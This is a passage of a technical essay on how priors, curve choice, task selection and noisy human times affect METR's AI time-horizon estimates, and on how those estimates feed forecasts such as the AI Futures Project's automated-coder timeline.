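| Algebraic test | Derivatives and a matrix rank, no data | Redundant parameters | Effects too small to measure |
| Fisher information | One fit, or a calculation before testing | Low precision near a given value | A missing upper or lower limit |
| Profile likelihood | A series of refits for each parameter | Flat directions and missing limits | Errors in the standard cutoff |
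| Data cloning | Several Bayesian fits, with several priors | Estimates that still follow the prior | Peculiarities of the one dataset |
| Precision growth | Bayesian fits to ever larger simulated datasets | Precision that levels off | Precision that grows, but too slowly to help |
| Parameter recovery | Many simulated datasets and fits | Bias and instability in realistic samples | Failures at values nobody simulated |

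For a curve with two parameters, all of these run quickly enough on an ordinary computer that time is no reason to skip them. Differences in speed matter for larger models. Profiling took Raue and colleagues about a minute per parameter, and Wieland and colleagues cite a model of a spreading chemical reaction for which Bayesian sampling was about ten times slower than profiling.

The main objection to all these checks is that they assume the model is correct. A profile of the time horizon shows which horizons fit the data if METR's curve is right. If the curve is wrong, the estimate can be precise but mistaken, as in the HIV survey. A recovery test that simulates from the same wrong curve will not reveal the error.

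Analysts usually respond by repeating the check under other curves, as METR has done with its own fits. Suppose the chance of success halves with every h hours of task length, so that h is again the 50% horizon. The cutoff of 3.84 then puts the lower limit at 29 hours, compared with 34 under METR's curve with a slope of 1 and 16 when the slope is free. An analyst can also simulate data from one curve and fit another to see how much the estimate shifts. Trying more curves cannot prove that any of them is right, but some conclusions hold for a whole class of curves. For example, five passes cannot set an upper limit under any curve where a longer horizon never lowers the chance of passing a 16-hour task.

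## Time horizons near the end of the task suite

METR has analyzed Claude Opus 4.6's results in many alternative ways. The model's 50% time horizon of about 12 hours falls where the task suite has few tasks, and the analyses show how far that estimate depends on a prior, on the shape of the curve and on which tasks are in the suite. All three matter more as a system gets closer to the longest tasks, so their effects are easy to confuse.

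### What the suite contains

METR fitted its time horizons to 228 tasks, the shortest of which takes a person about a second. The suite combines 66 very short tasks, 157 from the software collection HCAST and 5 research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for just 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the human times in the whole suite are expert estimates.

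The tasks also fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

This suite dates from January 2026. Its predecessor had 170 tasks, 14 of them at least eight hours long. METR reported that with the larger suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, Lee gives METR's 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. That upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the fitted curve to lengths that METR had not tested.

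METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Similarly, *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the systems it discusses, so solving one or two more would raise a system's horizon significantly.

METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic system, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. It also described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

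### A penalty that acted as a prior

METR's method is not Bayesian, but until March 3, 2026 its fits contained a prior by mistake. For each system, the software chose the horizon h and slope β that maximized

C·ℓ − β², with C = 10,

where ℓ is the weighted log-likelihood of the system's results. Subtracting a penalty such as β² is called regularization, and many statistical programs do it by default to keep estimates from becoming extreme. METR calls its use here a modelling mistake.

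To see why the penalty is a prior, divide the expression by C. This doesn't change which values maximize it, and gives ℓ − β²/C. A normal prior for β with mean 0 and variance τ² adds −β²/(2τ²) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The two terms are equal when

τ² = C/2.

So METR was reporting the peak of a posterior under a flat prior on ln h and a normal prior centered on zero for the slope. A slope of zero would mean a system does equally well on one-minute and ten-hour tasks, which nobody believed.

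With C = 10 the prior variance is 5, but this number alone doesn't show how strong the prior was. METR's formula gives the likelihood only up to a constant factor, and scaling all the task weights scales the prior variance by the same factor. In the correction, METR kept the penalty in its code but raised C to 100,000, which makes the prior's standard deviation a hundred times larger and leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

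The penalty made every curve shallower. It did not apply to h, so the fit could still adjust h until the weighted average of the predicted success rates equaled the average the system actually achieved. A shallower curve therefore pivots around a point near the middle of the data. If the log-odds of success are L at a pivot of length t₀, the horizon satisfies

ln h = ln t₀ + L/β.

For a strong system, L is positive and the horizon lies beyond the pivot, so a smaller β pushes it further out. For a weak system, L is negative and a smaller β pulls the horizon down. Suppose the pivot is at one hour and the penalty reduces the slope from 0.8 to 0.7:

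| Success on one-hour tasks | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8 | 3.9 hours | 42 minutes |
| 75% | 0.7 | 4.8 hours | 40 minutes |
| 25% | 0.8 | 15.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 25% | 0.7 | 12.5 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

METR found the same pattern in its own results. The penalty had raised the estimated 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

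A change of that size is small compared with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6's horizon was not prior-dominated in the sense of being mostly a product of this penalty. But the error systematically raised estimates for the newest systems and lowered them for the oldest, which made progress look slightly faster than the data implied. METR's published intervals could not have revealed this error because every refit to resampled data used the same penalty.

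### Other curves and other tasks

After the correction, Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, looked for other choices that affect the results. The table gives several of Barry's results for Opus 4.6 from the METR note. Values marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in the note.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
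| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes erased | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| One slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, Barry changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the system's 50% horizon fell by a quarter even though the change can only improve its record. This happened because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them. If a system passes nine out of ten such attempts, the results are about 39 times as probable under a success rate of 90% as under 99.9%. A few failures on short tasks can therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so that it crosses 50% at a longer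 task length.

Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial reduction in this test, probably because its time horizon is closest to the end of the suite. When a system fails many long tasks, those failures fix the crossing point regardless of what happens on the short tasks.

Using one slope for the whole curve also lets performance on long tasks distort the estimate for short ones. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that a system's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the system gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon. The improvement makes its success rate fall more gradually with task length, and the fit applies that gentler slope to short tasks too. METR favors a more flexible curve in principle, but says there are too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Reproducing METR's results also takes around 300,000 fits, mostly for the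 confidence intervals, so a slower method would add a lot of computing time.

Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. Some capped the success rate on easy tasks at 99.5% or replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly. Others minimized squared errors, which reduces the influence of surprising failures, or smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons of most other systems varied less.

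Barry compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each system's results on it from the rest. The version with a single slope for all systems predicted best. Barry had first tried pulling each system's slope toward the average, which amounts to a normal prior centered on the average slope. The predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and a single slope is the limiting case. Since a much stronger prior centered on the average improved the predictions, METR's original penalty was harmful because it pulled slopes toward zero.

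As with the default priors, good predictions within the suite are weaker evidence about the upper limit for a strong system.

The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Prompts and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks. Leaving those out cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, while most other systems changed by 5–10%. Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts at each, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%.

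A jump on public tasks could mean that the system had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimizing some measure of performance. Barry concludes that the scores are probably legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

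Barry considers task selection the main source of uncertainty, contributing a factor of two in either direction for many systems. The comparison supports this ranking, since the accidental prior changed recent horizons by up to 20% and reasonable alternative curves changed them by up to 35%, while leaving out about 15% of the tasks changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR's intervals include the uncertainty from task selection, which is a large part of why they are so wide, but not the uncertainty about the curve.

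### Errors in the human times

These fits all treat every task's length as exactly known. METR calculates a task's measured length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Barry compared people who had done the same task and estimated that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of the true length. For tasks with both an estimate and measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

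Noise of this size tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to appear at the top of the list if its error is positive. Suppose true lengths are centered on one hour, with a standard deviation of 2 in log hours, and an expert's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1.05 (Barry's figure). Combining this prior with the expert's estimate gives the estimate a weight of 0.78, so the best guess for a task that the expert put at 16 hours is about 9 hours.

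If many of the longest tasks are shorter than estimated, strong systems' time horizons have been overstated. Barry tested this in two ways. The first was to cap all task lengths at eight hours, which reduced recent 50% horizons by only 10–15% and left some systems above eight hours. A few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths therefore cannot fully explain the high horizons.

The second was a method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. Barry created 200 noisier datasets at each of several noise levels, refitted the model to each one and described the result by

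adjusted horizon / original horizon = exp(gλ),

where λ is the amount of added noise relative to the amount already present and g is a fitted constant. Setting λ = −1 then extrapolates to data without noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the horizon by about 57% on average, so removing it would lower the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The adjustment is very uncertain. In individual simulations, the effect of doubling the noise ranged from no change to a 150% increase, and the method assumes that the trend seen when adding noise also holds when removing it. Barry cannot rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. The result is somewhat more credible because the methods agree better after the adjustment. Four parametric versions gave horizons from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, while the standard fit and the common slope differed by more than three hours before the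 adjustment.

Almost all of Barry's changes lower the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6, and combining several of them brings it close to the bottom of METR's interval. Treating 12 hours as the middle of the plausible range therefore probably overstates what the system could do on tasks like those in this suite.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Estimates of the 80% horizon differ much more. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss claimed that METR's published 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The argument depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

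In Moss's model, the log-odds that a system with ability θ succeeds on a task are

a(θ − d), with d = c + k ln t + u.

As before, a is the task's discrimination, d is its difficulty, and u is its random adjustment, while c and k convert human time into difficulty. METR's curve has no u, and its slope varies between systems, whereas the discrimination in Moss's model varies between tasks.

Once u is in the model, an 80% horizon can have two meanings. The typical horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length (u = 0). The marginal horizon is the length at which it would complete 80% of randomly chosen tasks, averaging over all values of u.

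An example shows why the two definitions differ. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on tasks of a certain length and average difficulty, which make up a third of all tasks of that length. Another third are easier by 3 units of log-odds, so its chance on them is 99%. The rest are harder by the same amount, so its chance on them is 17%. Its average success rate is 65%, because the easier tasks can raise its chance by at most 20 percentage points, while the harder ones lower it by 63. The system would average 80% only on shorter tasks. If its chance on a task of average difficulty were 50%, the gains and losses would cancel, so the two definitions agree for 50% horizons.

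Moss found that difficulty varies a great deal, which creates a large gap between the typical and marginal horizons. METR had originally reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss's typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes. Moss prefers the marginal horizon because a user who gives a system a task doesn't know in advance whether it is unusually hard.

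A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition than to the typical one. METR fits the curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, including the hard ones, so the spread in difficulty already makes it shallower. For one of the newest systems in the data, the researcher compared METR's horizon of 42 minutes with about 110 minutes for Moss's typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. Moss accepted that METR had not been estimating the typical horizon, but argued that a method that never averages over u does not estimate the marginal one either.

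Barry had also used the marginal definition, in a separate Bayesian model, but got 80% horizons for recent leading systems that were about twice METR's, rather than shorter. The differences were mostly within the uncertainty. Doubling the 42 minutes above would give 84 minutes, about 17 times Moss's marginal figure.

Barry attributed the difference to Moss's treating measured and estimated human times alike. When an expert misjudges a task's length, the task looks unusually hard or easy for its length, and Moss's model counts the mistake as variation in difficulty. Barry handled the two groups separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference.

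The problem resembles the earlier one with a and b. If all the errors are normal and each task has a single reported time, the results show how widely difficulty scatters around reported length, but not how much of the scatter comes from real differences between tasks and how much from errors in the times. The marginal 80% horizon depends on that split, so a model that includes both parts has to get it from a prior. Moss predicted that such a model would be very prior-driven, and added in the same comment that 80% horizons probably already are.

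Having several people attempt the same task would separate the two parts, because the spread in their times shows how noisy the times are. Barry's estimates of the noise came from tasks with such repeated attempts. But there are almost no measured times for the longest tasks, so an analyst has to assume they are about as noisy as those for shorter tasks.

Moss did not test how other priors would change the results, and expected the choice of prior to matter little with so much data. That is plausible for the 50% horizons and the doubling time, since Moss and METR used different methods and got similar values. The marginal 80% horizon should be tested with other priors before anyone relies on it.

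### One conversion curve for all systems

Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, deal with a different assumption. Their first model replaces the straight line in METR's log-odds with a flexible curve f that never decreases:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t).

Each of the 26 AI systems has its own α, but they all share β and f. The function f is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Barry also tried splines, but with a separate one for each system, and they predicted no better than the common-slope model. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline predicted better because all the systems share it. Few systems have enough mixed results on their own to reveal the shape of their curve, but the 26 systems together have enough to reveal a shared one.

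Nguyen and Fithian use Barry's common-slope version as their baseline because it beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Their new models predicted held-out results even better. The largest and best-supported changes to the horizons came in the range where difficulty hardly rises with the time a task takes humans.

Like Moss's, their second model gives each task its own difficulty, and it adds a shared adjustment for each task family. It also accounts for the correlation between repeated attempts by the same system at the same task, which tend to have the same outcome. In one of the alternatives Barry tried, this correlation was 0.1, so eight attempts carried about as much information as 4.7 independent ones.

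Nguyen and Fithian fit this model by maximum likelihood, so it has no prior on the horizons. The estimates are more stable because the model assumes that human time translates into difficulty in the same way for every system. This assumption is easier to defend than a prior on one system's slope, since the data from all 26 systems bear on it. But it could fail if new training methods made long tasks disproportionately easy for the latest systems.

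The shared curve does not help above the longest task. Their spline continues in a straight line beyond its data, so a 60-hour horizon would depend on extending the last part of the curve, as it does in METR's model. They recommend publishing the conversion curve alongside the horizons, particularly when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

### Levels and rates of growth

The growth rate depends less on the human times than the horizons do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in November with different treatments of human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including uncertainty about the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

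A doubling time depends only on differences between the logarithms of horizons. If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, the logarithm of every horizon is too high by the same amount, and the trend line shifts without changing its slope.

METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and ignores those who failed. When someone gives up after ten hours, that suggests the task takes longer than the successful times imply. One of ErnestScribbler's corrections accounts for these failures and raises the horizons by 28–47%. Barry's adjustment for noise instead lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third. There are good arguments for both corrections, so even the direction of the net error in the human times is uncertain.

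An error that grows with task length would also affect the doubling time. If true times are proportional to the reported times raised to the power 1.1, the growth rate is 10% higher than it appears, and a doubling time of 4.3 months becomes 3.9. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster and make them look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for the information needed.

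### The longer suite of November 2026

Even the enlarged suite was nearly exhausted within weeks of its introduction, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR published results from a new suite on November 20, 2026, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, citing The Information. This account is third-hand and gives no uncertainty interval. A 40-hour week would be longer than any task in the old suite.

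Failures on longer tasks can set an upper limit on the time horizon without a prior, which passes alone cannot do. Suppose the system that passed five 16-hour tasks then fails five 160-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the likelihood peaks at 51 hours, and the usual cutoff gives an interval from 12 to 219 hours. For any positive slope, a system with a horizon above 160 hours would have at most a 3.1% chance of failing all five of the longer tasks.

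These limits are only as accurate as the estimated lengths of the long tasks. If the tasks the evaluators estimate at 160 hours really take 80, the best estimate drops from 51 to 36 hours and the upper limit from 219 to 141. Newsroom America describes the lengths of METR's new tasks as estimates. Independent errors partly cancel across many such tasks, but an error shared by all the estimates does not. A shared error would affect the newest systems most because their horizons depend on the longest tasks.

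The update also covers work that relies more on judgment and is harder to check. In one test, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon of a working week on automatically scored tasks therefore doesn't imply that a system can do a week of research, and adding longer tasks of the same kind would not show how large the difference is.

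## Growth curves and the level at which a forecast event occurs

Testing AI systems on longer tasks can improve estimates of what they can do now, but a forecast of when they will cross a higher threshold still depends on the assumed growth curve and required horizon. The choice of curve also determines how much the required horizon matters.

### Four curves that fit alike

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses four growth curves, each of which makes a system's ability a function of its release date. With a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. With a quadratic, the doubling time gets shorter. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve flattens at a ceiling.

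Moss scored each curve by the log probability it gave to results when predicting them from the rest of the data. The totals differed by at most about six points, and Moss considers the fits equally good. But the curves give very different dates for the 50% horizon to reach a month or 125 years:

| Curve | One month, mean | 95% credible interval | 125 years, mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
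| Linear | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The saturating curve is missing from the table because it almost never reaches even one month.

Each interval assumes that its curve is right. Treating the linear and quadratic curves as equally likely gives a mean date for reaching 125 years of about the end of March 2031, which is outside the linear curve's 95% interval. The fitted power law bends upward, so under that curve the data don't support slower-than-exponential growth. That is some evidence about the past few years, but the saturating curve fits the same years about as well and then levels off.

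Comparing the prior with the posterior exposed the problem with Moss's date of infinite growth, but this check would not detect the effect of choosing among these four curves, because the curve's shape is not a parameter in any of the fits. An analyst who reports only the linear result in effect assigns zero probability to every other shape, and the interval does not show this assumption.

Older data did not settle which curve to use. A METR researcher noted that results go back to 2019 and expected some of the curves to fit the earlier trend badly. When Moss added the older systems, the curves' predictive scores differed by only about three points, though the longer series had a kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

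A reader of the analysis later fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, estimated to fall in early 2024. Ability rose almost eight times as fast after the break as before it. When the reader combined the broken line with a single straight line to get the best predictions, the broken line received 64% of the weight, but the two fitted almost equally well. The reader also raised the standard deviation of the prior on errors in estimated task lengths from 0.8 to 1.25 in log minutes, which changed the results little.

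A break in the growth rate and a smooth acceleration imply different forecasts even if they fit past data equally well. An analyst can extend the recent doubling time if growth switched to a faster rate in 2024, but that doubling time is already too long if growth is speeding up continuously.

### When the required horizon matters

Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes T months, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

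T · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months,

or nT months if d = 1. The table starts from a one-hour horizon with T = 4, and counts 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Months if d = 1 | Months if d = 0.95 | Months if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | 30 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 50 | 38 | 29 |
| 125 years | 17.9 | 72 | 48 | 34 |
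| Infinite | no limit | never | 80 | 40 |

If the doubling time is constant, requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of one month delays the event by three and a half years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only about one year. Assuming faster acceleration therefore makes a forecast much less sensitive to the required horizon. But the date then depends on d, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. For a 125-year horizon, lowering d from 1 to 0.9 makes the date more than three years earlier.

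The value of d has little effect on the first few doublings. The first takes four months in every column, and the first three together take 12 months at d = 1 and 11 months at d = 0.9. If each measured horizon has an error as large as METR's, it takes many doublings to tell these growth paths apart, even though their forecasts differ by years.

### The requirement for an automated coder

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses both assumptions to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model first converts METR's trend from calendar time into effective compute, the amount of computation it would take to match a system's performance using present-day training methods.

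The model then extends the trend until the 80% horizon reaches a length the forecaster chose. It treats the effective compute at that point as the level at which an automated coder arrives. Other parts of the model, which cover computing power, research staff and AI's contribution to its own development, determine how soon a company reaches that level.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, initially set the required horizon at three years. His colleague Eli Lifland set it at 125 years, 5.4 doublings longer. Kokotajlo described the right value as uncertain, asking whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed.

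One commenter objected that the meaning of a three-year horizon is unclear. The AI might replace a person on a three-year project while getting the same feedback from a manager, or it might need less feedback than the person. The commenter called both three years and 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and the choice of research ideas become the bottleneck. A member of the team agreed about 125 years and said this was a large part of the reason for choosing a lower requirement. But fully automating coding is harder than automating enough of it to shift the bottleneck, so a long requirement is not obviously wrong.

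The project's experiments show how much the growth assumption matters. Kokotajlo's settings put the automated coder in 2029. Switching to exponential growth, with the other parameters unchanged, moved it to 2034, and shortening the doubling time to about four months brought it back to 2030. In another test, a team member started from the website's settings and used 0.99 for the parameter that controls how much easier or harder each doubling gets, which put the automated coder in January 2040. Raising only the required horizon, even to the highest value the website allowed, could not delay it that long.

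### The case for accelerating growth

The project's first model, published with *AI 2027* in 2025, gave exponential and accelerating growth roughly equal probability. The accelerating version started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In mid-2025, a critic who had worked through the code pointed out that this curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median arrival date of 2035.

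The critic also complained that the forecasters had treated the 10% reduction as certain, although it had a large effect on the result. Lifland gave the reduction a range in a revised version. This showed the uncertainty, but the range was still a judgment because METR's data contained little information about the reduction.

One argument for acceleration was that companies had shortened the delay between training a system and releasing it. The critic replied that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, because releases come closer together than the advances behind them. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

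The forecasters also cited the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 as evidence for continuing acceleration. The critic thought this evidence was weak, since growth might have moved to a faster exponential or received a one-time boost. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also leaned against treating the recent speedup as the start of a rise to infinity. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and companies had rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the outcomes of its attempts. Companies could not sustain that rate of increase, so he expected growth to slow toward its long-run rate, though he still thought continuing acceleration was plausible.

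Another argument was that later doublings require fewer new skills, so going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted this because AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from, and asked for a measurement of the supposed gain. That request seems right, since researchers could test the argument as systems reach longer tasks.

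The main theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth cannot reach in finite time. In comments on the AI Futures Project's model, a physicist replied that human careers are finite. By this argument, a ten-year horizon at 80% reliability would already be superhuman, and horizons could keep growing exponentially after that.

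Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which AI performs better than people on short tasks but gains less from additional time. The horizon is the point where the two performance curves cross. As AI improves, that point moves to longer tasks, and it disappears when AI performs better at every length. But he accepted that exponential growth with a lower required horizon was a reasonable alternative. Another reader defended an infinite horizon by comparing people with mice, which could not do some human tasks in any amount of time.

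As another commenter on the 2025 model explained, this argument concerns how capability translates into horizon length, and a different translation does not make capability grow faster. The argument therefore does not show that an automated coder will arrive sooner. The acceleration brings the forecast forward only if the required horizon stays the same. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that a system was an automated coder. That may be right once someone has measured such a horizon. Before then, an analyst who changes the growth curve should reconsider the required horizon too, as Kokotajlo did when he questioned keeping his other parameters fixed under exponential growth.

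### New measurements and new assumptions

When a forecast changes, readers may take this as a sign that the evidence has changed. The project's updates make it possible to separate the two to some extent:

| Update | Change in the forecast | New measurements | New assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder about 5 years later | 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected | Less help from AI before full automation, slower growth in compute and staff, limits on experiments |
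| April 2026 | Automated coder about 1.5 years earlier | METR's enlarged suite and three newer systems | Kokotajlo's required horizon cut from 3 years to 1 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Newer evidence on coding speed and revenue | Two more ways to set the level, and no deliberate slowdown |

The superhuman coder in the first row is a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. With median parameters and accelerating growth, its forecast date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes only about 0.6 years of this delay to the slower growth of 80% horizons. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI systems speed up research before they can fully automate coding. Part of that correction fixed a bug, and part accounted for new ideas getting harder to find.

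New measurements played a larger role in April. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. METR's new trend was faster, and newly tested systems had continued it.

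Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". In the simple formula with d = 0.95 and a one-hour starting horizon, shortening the first doubling from 5.5 to 4 months brings the date of a three-year horizon forward by 14 months. Reducing the required horizon to one year then brings the date forward by only about 4 more months. The full model may divide the change differently, but Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and he didn't announce a cut in his required horizon.

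Opus 4.6 extended the measured trend in Kokotajlo's forecast and also lowered the level he thought the forecast event required. Both changes make sense if the system was more useful than you would expect from its time horizon. But if it was impressive only because it could do longer tasks, the forecast counts the same evidence twice.

By August, the AI Futures Project considered it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to set the level, based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. The group gives uplift the most weight. In its simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With u for present uplift, the wait is

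5 · log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months.

These estimates give a wait of 21 months, or until about May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 adds only 4 months, so the estimate of present uplift matters more. Kokotajlo cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. He also cites an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4. With the other estimates unchanged, the wait would be 33 months at an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months at an uplift of 4. The forecast still depends on judgment, but better experiments could narrow the range for present uplift before an automated coder exists.

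The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar arrival dates, but acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independently measured estimates would be.

Kokotajlo's August forecast follows the combined model but puts the automated coder one month earlier. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down, so comparing them directly with earlier forecasts can be misleading.

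### A forecast that states its prior

The AI Futures website lets visitors change the parameters and see the effect. Tom Davidson's 2021 work on semi-informative priors, for the funder Open Philanthropy, depends on a prior even more explicitly. It estimates when artificial general intelligence will arrive by treating each year since AI research began in 1956 as a trial that could have succeeded.

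Let p be the probability assigned to success in the first year. In the simplest version, after n years without success, the probability for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n).

After 64 failures, an initial annual probability of p = 1/300 falls to 1/364, which gives a 4.2% probability of success in the 16 years after 2020. The corresponding probability is 1.5% for p = 1/1,000 and 8.9% for p = 1/100. Because the event has never happened, the history lowers all three estimates but cannot establish which prior is right.

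Davidson chose a range for p by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals, and showed how the answer changes across that range. This is a good way to report a prior-dominated estimate because a reader can disagree about p without reconstructing the rest of the model. But Davidson deliberately left out detailed evidence about how close current systems are to the goal, so the dates above are useful as an example of the method rather than as a current forecast.

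### Evidence from the workplace

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters should rely on AI's performance in actual work instead of extending benchmark results. OpenAI and Google had published success rates by task length for work inside the companies. Naam puts the workplace time horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

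Horizons estimated from general benchmark scores, using the scores' past relation to METR's results, are 41 times as long as Google's workplace figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from whose speed is used for the human time. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam cites an estimate that experts in a task's field could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of 3 or 4 unexplained.

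A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Adding 20 months to a forecast would be right only if its required horizon did not already allow for the gap. Naam notes that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected workplace horizons to be shorter, and Lifland had set a long required horizon partly because of the limits of METR's tasks. Adding the delay to a forecast like his could count the same problem twice.

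Naam claims that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts implied. If this holds, it would have a larger effect. Going from 16 minutes to one working month takes 9.3 doublings, which is about three years at four months per doubling but more than six at eight. Four months of data are a weak basis for choosing between these rates, especially if staff assigned harder work as the systems improved, which could hide some of the progress.

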